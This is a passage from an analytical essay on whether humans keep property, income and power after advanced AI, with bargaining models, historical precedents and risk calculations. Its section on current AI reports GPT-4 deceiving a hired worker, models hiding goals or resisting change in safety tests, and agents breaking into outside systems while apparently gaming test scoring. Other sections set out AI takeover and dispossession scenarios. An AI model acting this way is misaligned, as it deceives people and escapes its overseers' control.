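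By the second decade, however, the AIs can expect 720 from a war and will no longer settle for 350. Humans can expect only 80, so they will accept far less than 650, and with a bargaining weight of 0.05 they get 90. Humans who trusted the original deal would end up with 650 + 90, or 740, instead of the 1,280 they could expect from fighting early. To make waiting worthwhile, they would need 1,190 in the first decade, but there is only 1,000 to share. They may therefore attack early, even though war would leave the two sides with 400 less in total.

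This could happen even if the AIs did not lie. They may have meant to keep the agreement when they made it, or the AIs of the second decade may be different systems that never agreed to it.

A small shift in power does less harm. If the AIs' chance of winning rose only from 20 to 25 percent, humans could count on 610 in the second decade, so 670 in the first would be enough to keep the peace. Goldstein cites Fearon's view that rational parties may be able to avoid war by adjusting their bargains when power shifts gradually. He worries about AI because it may improve in sudden jumps, especially if AIs help to build better AIs. States have sometimes attacked to prevent a sudden jump in a rival's power, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. A war with AIs might also be harder to limit, because AIs may have no cities or civilians that both sides could agree to spare.

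Some deals themselves change the balance of power. One of Goldstein's examples is giving AIs the right to improve themselves. Owning property can have the same effect, since every chip an AI lawfully buys may make it harder to stop. Trade that keeps the peace at first would then help AIs become strong enough to threaten it. But Goldstein also reports that a rising power may have less reason to demand new terms if it profits from trade.

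If humans own the AI, the stronger party may be a group of people who control both the machines and the government. Acemoglu has explained that people in this position often can't choose whatever makes the economy largest and then bargain over the gains, because whoever controls the state also controls the courts that would have to enforce the bargain.

For example, suppose workers earn 60 of an economy's total output of 100 and might be able to stop full automation by striking. Automation would raise output to 300, so the owners offer the workers 100 a year to accept it, which would leave both sides better off. But once machines do all the work, the owners can stop paying and save 100 a year, perhaps losing only 10 to unrest. Workers who foresee this will strike, keeping output at 100, while those who don't will end up with nothing. The owners would gladly commit to the payments in advance,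 but nobody could enforce that commitment.

Workers would be somewhat safer if they received shares before automation. To take those shares, the owners would have to attack a form of property they also held, so Barnett's argument about precedent would apply to them.

### Would a very rich AI spare humans a little?

If AIs could take everything at almost no risk, trade and fear would no longer protect humans, who would keep only what AIs wanted to leave them. Yudkowsky doesn't expect AIs to leave them anything. He compares sparing the sunlight that falls on Earth, about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, to Bernard Arnault giving away $77. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have a use for even that small share.

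This is a strong objection to the view that AIs would leave humans enough simply because enough would be a tiny share. But AIs might still care about humans slightly. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that AIs trained on human writing could acquire about as much concern for us as we might have for a civilization of intelligent octopuses. We would probably not let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources. People treat farm animals badly because they benefit from it, whereas very advanced AIs would need nothing from humans and so would have no such motive. In that future, humans would permanently lose nearly all of the universe's resources but could live very well on the remainder.

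Several commenters on the essay are less hopeful. One worries that an impatient AI might convert the whole living world into computers before it could save people using few resources. The essayist accepts that a stingy AI could keep only humanity's genetic data and cultural records and recreate humanity at a more convenient time, which would kill everyone now alive.

Another commenter points out that people who depend on a billionaire's generosity can't choose what he pays for. Jeff Bezos, for example, recovered Apollo 11 rocket engines from the ocean floor and gave them to a museum. AIs might likewise preserve whatever interested them about humanity, such as scans of people's brains, instead of giving people the lives they would choose.

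AIs that cared only slightly about humans might also give them too little to make up for what they had lost. If AIs gave humans 0.1 percent of total income and humans had no other income, the average person would take about 43 years of 20 percent growth, or 91 years of 10 percent growth, to catch up with the no-AI baseline. But AIs that cared about humans could help people who own nothing, while respect for property alone would not help them.

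### Losing property without theft

AIs might not need to break any law to get what humans own. Another critic of relying on property rights points out that companies already use manipulative advertising, write contracts full of small print, win over their regulators and lobby for new laws. The critic expects AIs much smarter than today's companies to do these things so well that most people would lose everything.

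Even small yearly losses could ruin someone who lives on the returns from her capital. A woman with $200,000 that earns 20 percent a year can spend $40,000 a year indefinitely. But she might agree to bad contracts that, together with high fees, take 3 percent of her capital each year. If she doesn't cut her spending, she will then run out of money in the thirteenth year.

New laws could have a larger effect. A retired couple might live on $40,000 a year and own a house on land that would rent for $2,000 a year. If AI companies wanted land for data centers and rents rose 50-fold, a tax equal to the full rent would cost the couple $100,000 a year. They couldn't avoid the loss by selling, because nobody would pay for land whose entire rent goes to the government. Every landowner would face the same tax, so it would be hard to call it theft from humans. If the government shared the revenue among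 people, the couple might still come out ahead. If AIs decided how to spend it, the couple would have to move out and would get nothing for their land.

Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should be able to vote. They observe that few governments tax foreign companies or non-citizens so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because the government would lose the benefits of dealing with them. Humans with nothing left to sell could not count on the same restraint.

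In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and his co-authors describe a broader process of this kind. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, people lose influence over all three, and each loss makes the others worse. Companies that earn money without workers can lobby for rules that suit them, and governments that depend on those companies' taxes have less reason to refuse. This can happen without any AI planning a takeover, even if each system does exactly what its owner asked. Drago and Laine make a similar argument about rulers who no longer need their citizens, but gradual disempowerment could happen even if those rulers wished everyone well.

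Some critics doubt that people would let this happen if they had AI advisers they could trust. A good adviser would read the small print, explain what a new law would do and help people organize against it. That would prevent many of the losses that come from ignorance, but it would help less against competition. A country that kept people in charge of its companies and ministries might grow more slowly than its rivals, and its citizens could feel forced to hand control to AI even if they understood what they were giving up.

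Others accept that people would lose influence but doubt that they would become poorer. Barnett expects humans to lose most of their power and still live comfortably. Defenders of free markets add that past economic reforms have usually produced more winners than losers. But most humans could still lose if the winners were a trillion AIs and a few rich people. Lawful dispossession could hurt the typical person whether the property went to AIs or to a few rich people, but it would reduce average human wealth only if the property went to AIs.

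### Do today's AI systems keep to the law?

In 2024 Barnett pointed to the generally cooperative behavior of GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, as a hopeful sign. That evidence is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 mostly answered questions, and OpenAI could turn it off at any time, so it had little opportunity to take anyone's property. It also deceived someone in a safety test that Salib and Goldstein recall. It asked a worker hired online for help with a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and when the worker asked why it needed help, it pretended to be a blind person.

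They also cite later experiments in which models concealed their goals during safety tests or resisted attempts to change them. In one, Anthropic had deliberately trained the model to have unwanted goals. That experiment shows that a model can hide such goals, but it doesn't measure how often models develop them by accident.

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into outside organizations' computer systems without permission during security tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the OpenAI case and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

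These break-ins count against the idea that AIs reliably absorb respect for other people's property from human culture. They are weaker evidence against Barnett's practical reasons, because the agents owned nothing, nobody could sue or fine them, and they had no future income to lose by breaking the law. Salib and Goldstein want to change those conditions, but no one has yet tested whether AIs that own property would protect everyone else's.

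## What happened to groups that lost their economic role?

AIs have never owned property on a large scale, so both sides of the debate look for precedents. Optimists point to pensioners, children and the citizens of Qatar, who live well without doing much of the work, while pessimists point to hand-loom weavers, colonized peoples and horses. These groups differed in what they owned, how much power they had and whether anyone still needed them.

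### Pensioners and children

Retired people in rich democracies are the most encouraging case. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, people over 65 have about 88 percent of the population's average income. The official US poverty rate for people aged 65 and over fell from 35 percent in 1959 to about 10 percent in 2023, when the rate for children was about 15 percent.

Pensioners have several advantages, and it is hard to tell which matters most. Many own a house or have savings. They also paid contributions for decades, so most people think they have earned their pensions. And they are more likely to vote than young adults. In the 2020 presidential election, 76 percent of US citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24. But votes can't always protect a pension. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after 2010 because the foreign lenders who kept its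 government solvent insisted on it.

Children own almost nothing and can't vote, yet they gained a great deal when they stopped working. Barnett and colleagues note that children on traditional farms started helping as young as five. But the historian Jane Humphries, who studied more than 600 autobiographies of British working men, found that child labor became more common in the early decades of industrialization. Some machines made children more useful. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, cite an estimate that by the mid-1820s one boy with two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver working at home. Parliament did not ban children under nine from most textile mills until 1833.

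Children eventually did well mainly because their parents earned more and shared it with them, and partly because parents and governments expected them to become productive adults. An unemployed 50-year-old bookkeeper usually has no such relationship with the owners of AI companies.

### Citizens of oil and gas states

According to Barnett and colleagues, Qatar's minimum pension is worth more than $5,700 a month, and citizens can retire at 50. Citizens have little say over their government, which the emir appoints. In 2024 Qatar stopped electing most of its legislative council after a single election. Migrants do nearly all the work and get no such pension, so the pension depends on citizenship rather than usefulness. Only a few hundred thousand people are citizens, and they share the income from some of the world's largest gas reserves, so the state can afford to be generous. Citizens also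 staff the ministries and command the police and army, which gives them more power than their small part in the economy suggests.

Norway is a weaker precedent than it appears, because its citizens never lost their economic role. About seven in ten Norwegians aged 15 to 74 have jobs. Norway was also already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969. The government taxes companies' oil and gas profits at 78 percent and invests the proceeds abroad through a public fund, which held about 19.7 trillion kroner at the end of 2024, or more than $300,000 per citizen. It aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund each year, or roughly $9,000 per person, which is a valuable supplement but too little for most Norwegians to live on.

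Equatorial Guinea, ruled by the same president since 1979, shows what can happen without such institutions. Oil gave it one of the highest levels of output per person in Africa, but a household survey in 2006, about a decade into the boom, found that roughly three quarters of the population was poor.

Drago and Laine base their argument about AI on states like this one. Economists call the problem the resource curse, and the evidence for it is mixed. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found in 1995 that countries that relied heavily on exporting natural resources in 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades. But a country whose other industries are failing will export little except raw materials, so slow growth may cause the reliance on resources rather than the reverse. In 2016 Tomas Havranek and his co-authors reviewed 43 studies of resources and growth. About 40 percent of the studies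 found that resources slowed growth, 40 percent found no effect and 20 percent found a benefit. The reviewers considered the overall support for the curse weak once they allowed for journals' preference for striking results.

Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found that natural resources slow growth mainly where institutions are bad. Political scientists disagree about whether oil keeps autocrats in power. Michael Ross finds that it has since the 1970s, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using data back to 1800, found no such effect. This research gives some reason to worry about governments that don't need their citizens' work, especially where citizens already had little control over them, but it doesn't show that such governments usually neglect their people.

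### British landowners

The landed aristocracy is the best example of a group that lost most of its share of the economy without becoming poorer. Land rents fell from 21.8 percent of British national income in 1770 to 8.5 percent in 1860, according to *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020). The paper's growth rates imply that the economy was about 4.6 times as large by then, so total rents still rose by roughly three quarters. Nobody knows how much landowners would have received if Britain had not industrialized, and rents might have risen anyway because a growing population would have needed more food.

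Landowners also dominated Parliament for most of this period. They used it to restrict grain imports until 1846, which raised the rents they collected and the price of bread. Their position worsened once cheap American grain arrived in the 1870s and they no longer had enough votes to keep it out. Parliament began taxing large inheritances more heavily in 1894, and in 1911 it took away the House of Lords' power to veto laws. Aristocrats kept their income for a century after industry overtook farming, but they controlled the government for much of that time.

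### Did British workers gain from industrialization?

*Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) gives the best-known estimates of wages and output during Britain's industrialization. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent while real wages rose by only 12 percent, and the share of income going to profits rose from about 20 percent to more than 40 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 percent compared with 90 percent.

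Other historians are less pessimistic about the early decades.

| Estimate for 1780–1840 | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | 46% | 12% |
| Crafts | 38% | 21% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf, as cited by Crafts | – | 35% |
| Clark, as cited by Crafts | – | 46.5% |

Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher wage estimates. But Crafts puts labor's share of income at 61 percent in 1770, 56 percent in 1800 and 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to about half by mid-century. They differ mainly because Crafts measures wages against the price of what workers produced, and Allen against the price of what they bought. Cotton cloth was getting cheaper much faster than food, so mill workers could receive a constant share of the earnings from cloth and still be able to buy little more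 bread. On Crafts's figures, profits rose as a share of income at the expense of landowners rather than workers.

Neither comparison shows how workers would have fared without the new machines. Real wages in 1820 were only about 12 percent higher than in 1770. But the population had grown unusually fast, and Crafts calculates that such growth would have cut wages by about 25 percent in earlier times. If so, workers in 1820 earned about 50 percent more than they would have without industrialization. This may overstate the benefit of the machines, because the population might have grown more slowly in a poorer economy.

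In Allen's model, wages eventually rose once owners had built up enough capital per worker by reinvesting their growing profits. Acemoglu and Johnson instead emphasize new kinds of work and workers' political power. Fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote before 1832, and the law prevented workers from bargaining together. Both explanations assume that employers still needed workers, which would no longer be true after full automation. Growth during early industrialization was also very slow compared with AI forecasts. On Crafts's figures, output per worker grew by less than 1 percent a year even between 1830 and 1860.

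### The hand-loom weavers

National averages don't show what happened to the weavers who worked at home. They owned little besides a loom and a skill that was easy to learn. Machines helped them at first, because mechanical spinning produced huge amounts of cheap yarn that someone had to weave. Their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then power looms spread. By 1830 pay was back at 75 pence, although prices were higher than in 1770, and by 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds around 1820.

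The number of weavers kept growing while their pay collapsed, so a count of jobs would not have shown the damage. They had few better options, because cotton mills were not hiring enough people to absorb them and real wages in the mills fell by about 10 percent between 1806 and 1820. When perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in 1819 to demand political reform, the authorities broke up the meeting by force. Buyers of cotton cloth gained from the power loom, but the weavers could not save enough on their own clothes to make up for what they had lost.

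High pay had helped ruin the weavers. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates that the first commercially successful power loom, which passed the shuttle across the cloth 35 times a minute, was worth using only because weavers earned so much. If their pay relative to laborers' wages had stayed as low as it was around 1770, a power loom would have needed to run about twice as fast to compete, a speed engineers didn't reach until shortly before 1822. This supports Trammell and Patel's argument that rising wages give firms more reason to build machines that replace workers.

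### Losing common land by law

In 1750, villagers in more than a third of English parishes farmed scattered strips in large open fields and shared the use of common land, according to a Hoover Institution essay. Over the next eighty years Parliament passed thousands of acts that divided this land into separate private farms. The owners of three quarters of a parish's land, measured by value, could impose this on everyone else, even if those owners were a single family.

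*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) estimates that enclosure increased wheat yields by about 10 percent on average, and by 45 percent in parishes where enclosure depended on how Parliament handled local petitions. It also finds that enclosure made land ownership considerably more unequal and led more people to move away. Some people received no compensation for the rights they lost, and some small owners probably had to sell because they couldn't pay their share of the costs. According to the Cato Institute, the number of small landowners fell by 21 percent in enclosed Northamptonshire parishes and did not change in unenclosed ones.

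Historians still disagree about how much harm enclosure did. Allen (2009) rejects the view that it drove workers off the land, partly because local poor relief paid men to stay. Measures of land ownership and migration can't show how much income a family lost when it could no longer graze a cow on the common. But enclosure is a close precedent for the fear that AIs or their owners could take people's property legally. The losers had customary rights that were hard to prove, and they had almost no influence over the Parliament that abolished those rights.

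### Indigenous peoples and samurai

Indigenous peoples in North America owned a lot of land and gained from trade with Europeans. The economic historians Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis found that when fur prices rose in the eighteenth century, Cree hunters near Hudson Bay earned more for each pelt and bought more luxuries. Trade protected them as long as Europeans wanted furs more than land. Farther south, settlers wanted the land and had little economic need for the people living on it.

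The Cherokee had a written constitution and treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 and 1839 the US government drove about 16,000 Cherokee from their homes, and perhaps a quarter of them died. The sociologist Justin Farrell and his co-authors estimated in 2021 that Indigenous nations have lost about 99 percent of the land they held in what is now the United States.

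Carvalho considers the devastation of colonized societies the closest precedent for his worst AI scenario. The two differ in important ways, since European diseases killed a large part of the Indigenous population and Indigenous nations had no vote in the governments that took their land. The Cherokee case is still strong evidence against relying on trade and formal property rights alone, because the stronger party broke its own law when it wanted the land badly enough.

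Carvalho's milder example is the samurai, whose skill with swords was no match for conscripted peasants with rifles. Samurai had lived on hereditary stipends, which resembled a basic income that depends on the government's goodwill. The new Japanese government found the stipends too expensive, and in 1876 it forced samurai to exchange them for bonds, which paid many of them much less. Some rebelled the following year, and a conscript army defeated them.

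### Horses

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. The economic historian Gregory Clark points out that there was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Barnett fears the same for human workers. Horses owned nothing, so they could not live on rising profits from tractors. They also had no votes or pensions, and their owners could breed fewer of them.

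The US horse population has since recovered to more than 6 million, because people enjoy riding and keeping horses. Many of these horses probably live better than cart horses did. The average welfare of living horses would therefore be higher, but that average leaves out the millions that owners slaughtered or never bred. Average human income could mislead in the same way if AI made some people very rich while others could no longer afford to live or have children.

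### What did the protected groups have in common?

| Group | Owned | Political power | Family ties to the powerful | Still needed | Legal protection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirees | Homes, savings | Votes | Many | Little | Strong | Kept a good income |
| Children | Nothing | None | Parents | As future workers | Came late | Gained |
| British landowners | Most land | Dominated Parliament | Very close | For their land | Strong | Smaller share, higher income |
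| Qatari citizens | A claim on gas income | Little | Some | Partly | Strong | Gained |
| Norwegians | A public fund | Votes | Many | Yes | Strong | Gained |
| British workers | Little | Very few votes | Few | Yes | Weak | Gained late |
| Hand-loom weavers | Looms, a skill | Very few votes | Few | Less and less | Weak | Lost most of their income |
| Users of common land | Customary rights | Very few votes | Few | As laborers | Weak | Many lost land |
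| Cherokee | Land | None in US politics | Few | Little | Ignored | Lost their homeland |
| People of Equatorial Guinea | No share of the oil | Almost none | Few | Little | Weak | Most stayed poor |
| Horses | Nothing | None | None | No | Very little | Numbers collapsed |

The groups that did well had influence over the state, were small and favored by the state, or had relatives who supported them. Being needed for their work was neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well. Pensioners do well although few of them work, while British factory workers waited decades for a substantial raise although the mills couldn't run without them. Owning property did not reliably protect people either. British landowners kept their property while they controlled the government, but the Cherokee lost theirs to a government they had no part in.

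This pattern is more encouraging if humans own the AI and most people can still vote. If AIs owned most property and controlled the government, humans would have no family ties to the AIs and perhaps no votes that mattered, so their position would be closer to that of the Cherokee.

But eleven cases can't show how much each advantage matters, especially since the advantages tend to come together. Retirees have nearly all of them and horses have almost none. People also choose these examples because they suit an argument. The list includes British landowners, for example, but not Russian ones, whose estates the Bolsheviks took without compensation in 1917. A few cases can refute a sweeping claim, such as that people whose work nobody needs always end up poor, or that a growing economy always benefits everyone in it, but they can't show how likely either outcome would be after AGI. In all of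 these cases, even the most powerful people still depended on other humans to grow their food and fight their wars.

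## What could outweigh a higher income?

Comparisons like these leave out much of what people care about, because money, land and food are the easiest things to count. Someone with a higher income than she would have had without AI could still be worse off if AI lowered her social standing, made her feel useless, took away her say in politics or killed her.

### How much risk is a tenfold income worth?

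Suppose that building AI is a single gamble. With probability *p* it kills everyone, and otherwise it permanently multiplies what people can consume. Let *u_a* be the value of a year of life with AI and *u_0* the value of a year without it, and let death count as zero. AI is worth the risk only if

(1 − *p*) × *u_a* > *u_0*

The break-even risk is therefore 1 − *u_0* / *u_a*. To calculate it, we need to know how much better a richer life is. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

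The answer also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of its level without AI. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and a year is worth 6 + ln(*c*). A tenfold rise in consumption raises that from 6 to 8.3, so the break-even risk is 1 − 6 / 8.3, or about 28 percent.

Economists often assume that extra consumption loses value faster than this. With a relative risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and a year is worth 7 − 1 / *c*. A tenfold rise in consumption increases the value of a year from 6 to 6.9, so the break-even risk is about 13 percent. Since a year can never be worth more than 7, no increase in income from AI would justify a risk above 1/7, or about 14 percent.

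| Consumption compared with no AI | Break-even risk, logarithmic utility | Break-even risk, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6% | 5% |
| 2 times | 10% | 8% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 100 times | 43% | 14% |

Everyone faces the same risk of extinction, but the gains may go to a few. If AIs own most of the economy and humans only double their consumption, the break-even risk is 8 to 10 percent, however large the economy becomes. A worker whose income falls has no reason to accept any risk.

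Poor people who shared in the gains could reasonably accept more risk than rich people. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a risk of up to 29 percent in return for unlimited wealth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept at most 7 percent.

Barnett estimates a 5 percent chance of extinction from misaligned AGI, assuming transformative AI arrives this century. This estimate leaves out other ways AI could kill people, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons. To justify a 5 percent risk in the simple gamble, consumption would have to end up 37 percent above its no-AI level with logarithmic utility, or 46 percent above it with a risk aversion of 2.

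### What Jones found

Jones first considers a society that can run an AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. The society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the 1 percent risk of extinction then cancels the 10 percent gain.

With logarithmic utility, society should stop pursuing AI-driven growth after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached about one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk has reached 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up", and the example mostly shows how much the answer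 depends on them.

In a second model, closer to the simple gamble, society chooses between ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and AI, which carries a single risk at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
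| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1 percent, about half the 14 percent limit in the simple gamble. The limit is lower because people would have become much richer without AI. By this measure, Barnett's 5 percent risk is almost exactly at the break-even point for 10 percent growth if risk aversion is 2, and far above it if risk aversion is 3.

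The calculation may still make AI look better than it is. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think the risk of extinction is much worse, because extinction would also end everything they hoped to leave behind.

### Longer lives, and the deaths AI might prevent

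In the last column of the table, AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Even for cautious people, a risk of more than 25 percent can then be worth taking, because doubling their lifespan gives them twice as many years to enjoy, whereas extra consumption, such as a second car, adds little to each year.

About 170,000 people die every day, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a world without AI is therefore dangerous too. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about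 1,400 years left. Launching superintelligence would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of extinction was below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400).

This figure depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Years left without AI | Years left with AI | Discount on future years | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | none | 97% |
| 40 | 1,400 | 3% a year | 44% |
| 40 | 60 | none | 33% |
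| 50 | 60 | none | 17% |

The last row allows for medical progress that would have happened without AI. Nobody has shown that AI can stop aging, so the lower rows seem a safer guide than the first. But AI might also make life healthier. If each of the 60 years were twice as good as each of the 40, the break-even risk would rise from 33 to 67 percent.

AI could also prevent other disasters, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. Suppose humanity has a 3 percent chance of dying out without AI, and AI would remove this danger. In the simple gamble with tenfold consumption and a risk aversion of 2, the break-even risk rises from 13 to about 16 percent. But AI could also make pandemics and wars more likely.

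Medicine may be the best hope for people who own nothing. Many drugs are cheap to make once developed, so a cure could reach people who got no share of AI profits, as long as someone supplied it at a price they or their government could afford.

### Is it better to wait?

Society could delay launching AI rather than do it at once or never. In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting makes AI safer, but one in 40 of the people now alive dies each year in the meantime. Suppose the initial risk of extinction is 50 percent. If safety research halves the risk every year, the best wait under his formula is about four years, which lowers the risk to 3 percent. If research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, the best wait is about nine years, and the remaining risk is 19 percent. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, it is best to launch immediately, because too many people would die before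 waiting made much difference.

The assumed death rate of one person in 40 each year makes short delays look worse than they are. At 170,000 deaths a day, the actual rate is about one in 130. With that rate, the best wait in the first example would be more than five years.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy is often to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, because researchers could learn most from testing the finished system. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret military projects or turn into a permanent ban.

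The acceptable risk also depends on how long a person has left to live. If AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67 percent, while someone with 60 years left should accept only 25 percent. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worst off, who include many of the old, sick and poor, would favor an earlier launch. He rejects the view that life beyond about 70 adds little. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health.

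Unlike a patient who chooses surgery, however, an AI company that launches a dangerous system also risks the lives of people who would have refused. An earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent but that selfish decision-makers should accept even more, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to them.

One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that Bostrom leaves out people's desires for their children to be happy, for the world to continue and for their surroundings to make sense to them. Another critic complains that his arithmetic could favor killing 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for a very long time. Bostrom replies that he never meant the 97 percent figure as an acceptable risk, and that he wouldn't rely on the interests of existing people alone. In *Full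 speed ahead*, Haggstrom still reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing AI development, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Giving more weight to future generations can strengthen or weaken the case for AI-driven growth. In Jones's model, with a risk aversion of 2 and unlimited consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because the model then includes the extra years of many future people.

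### Does it matter if others have far more?

Suppose everyone survives and one woman's income is twice what it would have been without AI, while average income is ten times as high. Whether she feels better off may depend on how much she compares herself with others. If her well-being equals ln(own income) − *k* × ln(average income), where *k* measures the strength of that comparison, she gains ln(2), or 0.69, from her own higher income and loses *k* × ln(10), or 2.3 × *k*, from the rise in average income. She is worse off if *k* is above about 0.3.

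Surveys suggest that *k* could be that high, at least for comparisons with people nearby. Erzo Luttmer found in 2005 that a rise in neighbors' earnings reduced Americans' happiness about as much as an equal fall in their own income. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the smaller income. Far fewer chose a shorter vacation in order to have more time off than others, which suggests that a life of leisure might keep most of its appeal even if others had more leisure.

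Such concerns can make someone unhappy even if they are spiteful or petty, which is how Econlib treats them in discussing a similar question. *Keeping Up With Everybody* (2026) recalls the economist Thorstein Veblen's point that competition for status defeats itself. If one family buys a bigger house to impress the neighbors, and the neighbors do the same, they all spend more without gaining status.

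Richard Easterlin observed in 1974 that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had hardly become happier as the country grew richer. Later work by Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers suggests that absolute income matters too. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and saw no income at which the benefit stopped. *The Core Value of Public Policy Should be Equality* (Glick, Lozada and Bush, 2026) argues that reducing inequality can raise well-being even without economic growth. None of this research covers a society ten times as rich as today's richest countries.

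Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality after full automation set off a debate. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson replies that if robots can do everything, everyone can have every material thing they want. He thinks the remaining worry is mostly envy, which social media has already made worse by showing ordinary people the lives of the very rich. A London School of Economics article similarly describes people who feel deprived although they are objectively well off.

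The blogger Scott Alexander is even less worried. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he jokes that the worst case for people left behind is owning a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth. Alexander thinks there is little chance of an outcome between extinction and almost limitless wealth. But the growth rates most economists expect leave a wide range of outcomes in between, in which many people could struggle to pay the rent. *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that today's property rights would last long enough for anyone to own a galaxy.

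Thompson and Alexander are probably right that great fortunes far away would not spoil a comfortable life, since people mostly compare themselves with neighbors and colleagues. Thompson suggests that people would stop thinking about the rich who moved to other galaxies. For the same reason, people might mind less if AIs owned most of the wealth than if their former classmates did. But Trammell and Patel also worry about poverty in countries without capital and about who would hold power, and neither of those concerns is about envy.

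### Would people miss being needed?

Losing a job usually makes people unhappier than the loss of pay alone can explain. After the main factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, researchers found that the unemployed borrowed fewer library books, although they had much more time to read. If AI did all the work, many people could lose their daily routine, their colleagues and the feeling that others depended on them.

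Many retired people live well without jobs. In a 2014 study, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. This suggests that part of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to do what others expect. Similarly, Andrew Clark found that unemployment hurt people in Britain less if many others around them were also out of work. If nobody had to work, people might stop being ashamed of not working.

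Heirs can live well without anyone needing their labor. Lottery winners offer better evidence of how unearned wealth affects people, because chance decides who gets the money. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found that Swedes who had won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later. But many winners kept working, and they could still find a job if they got bored. Retirees live without paid work too, but they often have a career to look back on, and their families may depend on them for childcare. A 20-year-old who has never had the chance to do useful work might find a lifetime of leisure harder.

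She could still be needed as a friend, a parent or a partner. Thompson expects people to keep wanting human company and human art, and to keep competing for each other's affection, even if robots are better at everything else. This seems plausible, and people can need her in these ways without paying her.

In the earlier calculation, with a risk aversion of 2, a tenfold rise in consumption makes a year of life only 15 percent more valuable. If a person's loss of purpose made each year 10 percent less valuable, she would still gain, but the highest risk of extinction worth taking would fall from 13 to about 3 percent. If the loss were 15 percent, tenfold consumption would not make up for it even with no risk of extinction. Nobody has measured how large the loss would be.

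### What is political control worth?

People's control over their government protects their incomes, especially once they can no longer threaten to stop working. A reader of Astral Codex Ten points out that rulers could then halve the payments of anyone whose opinions they dislike.

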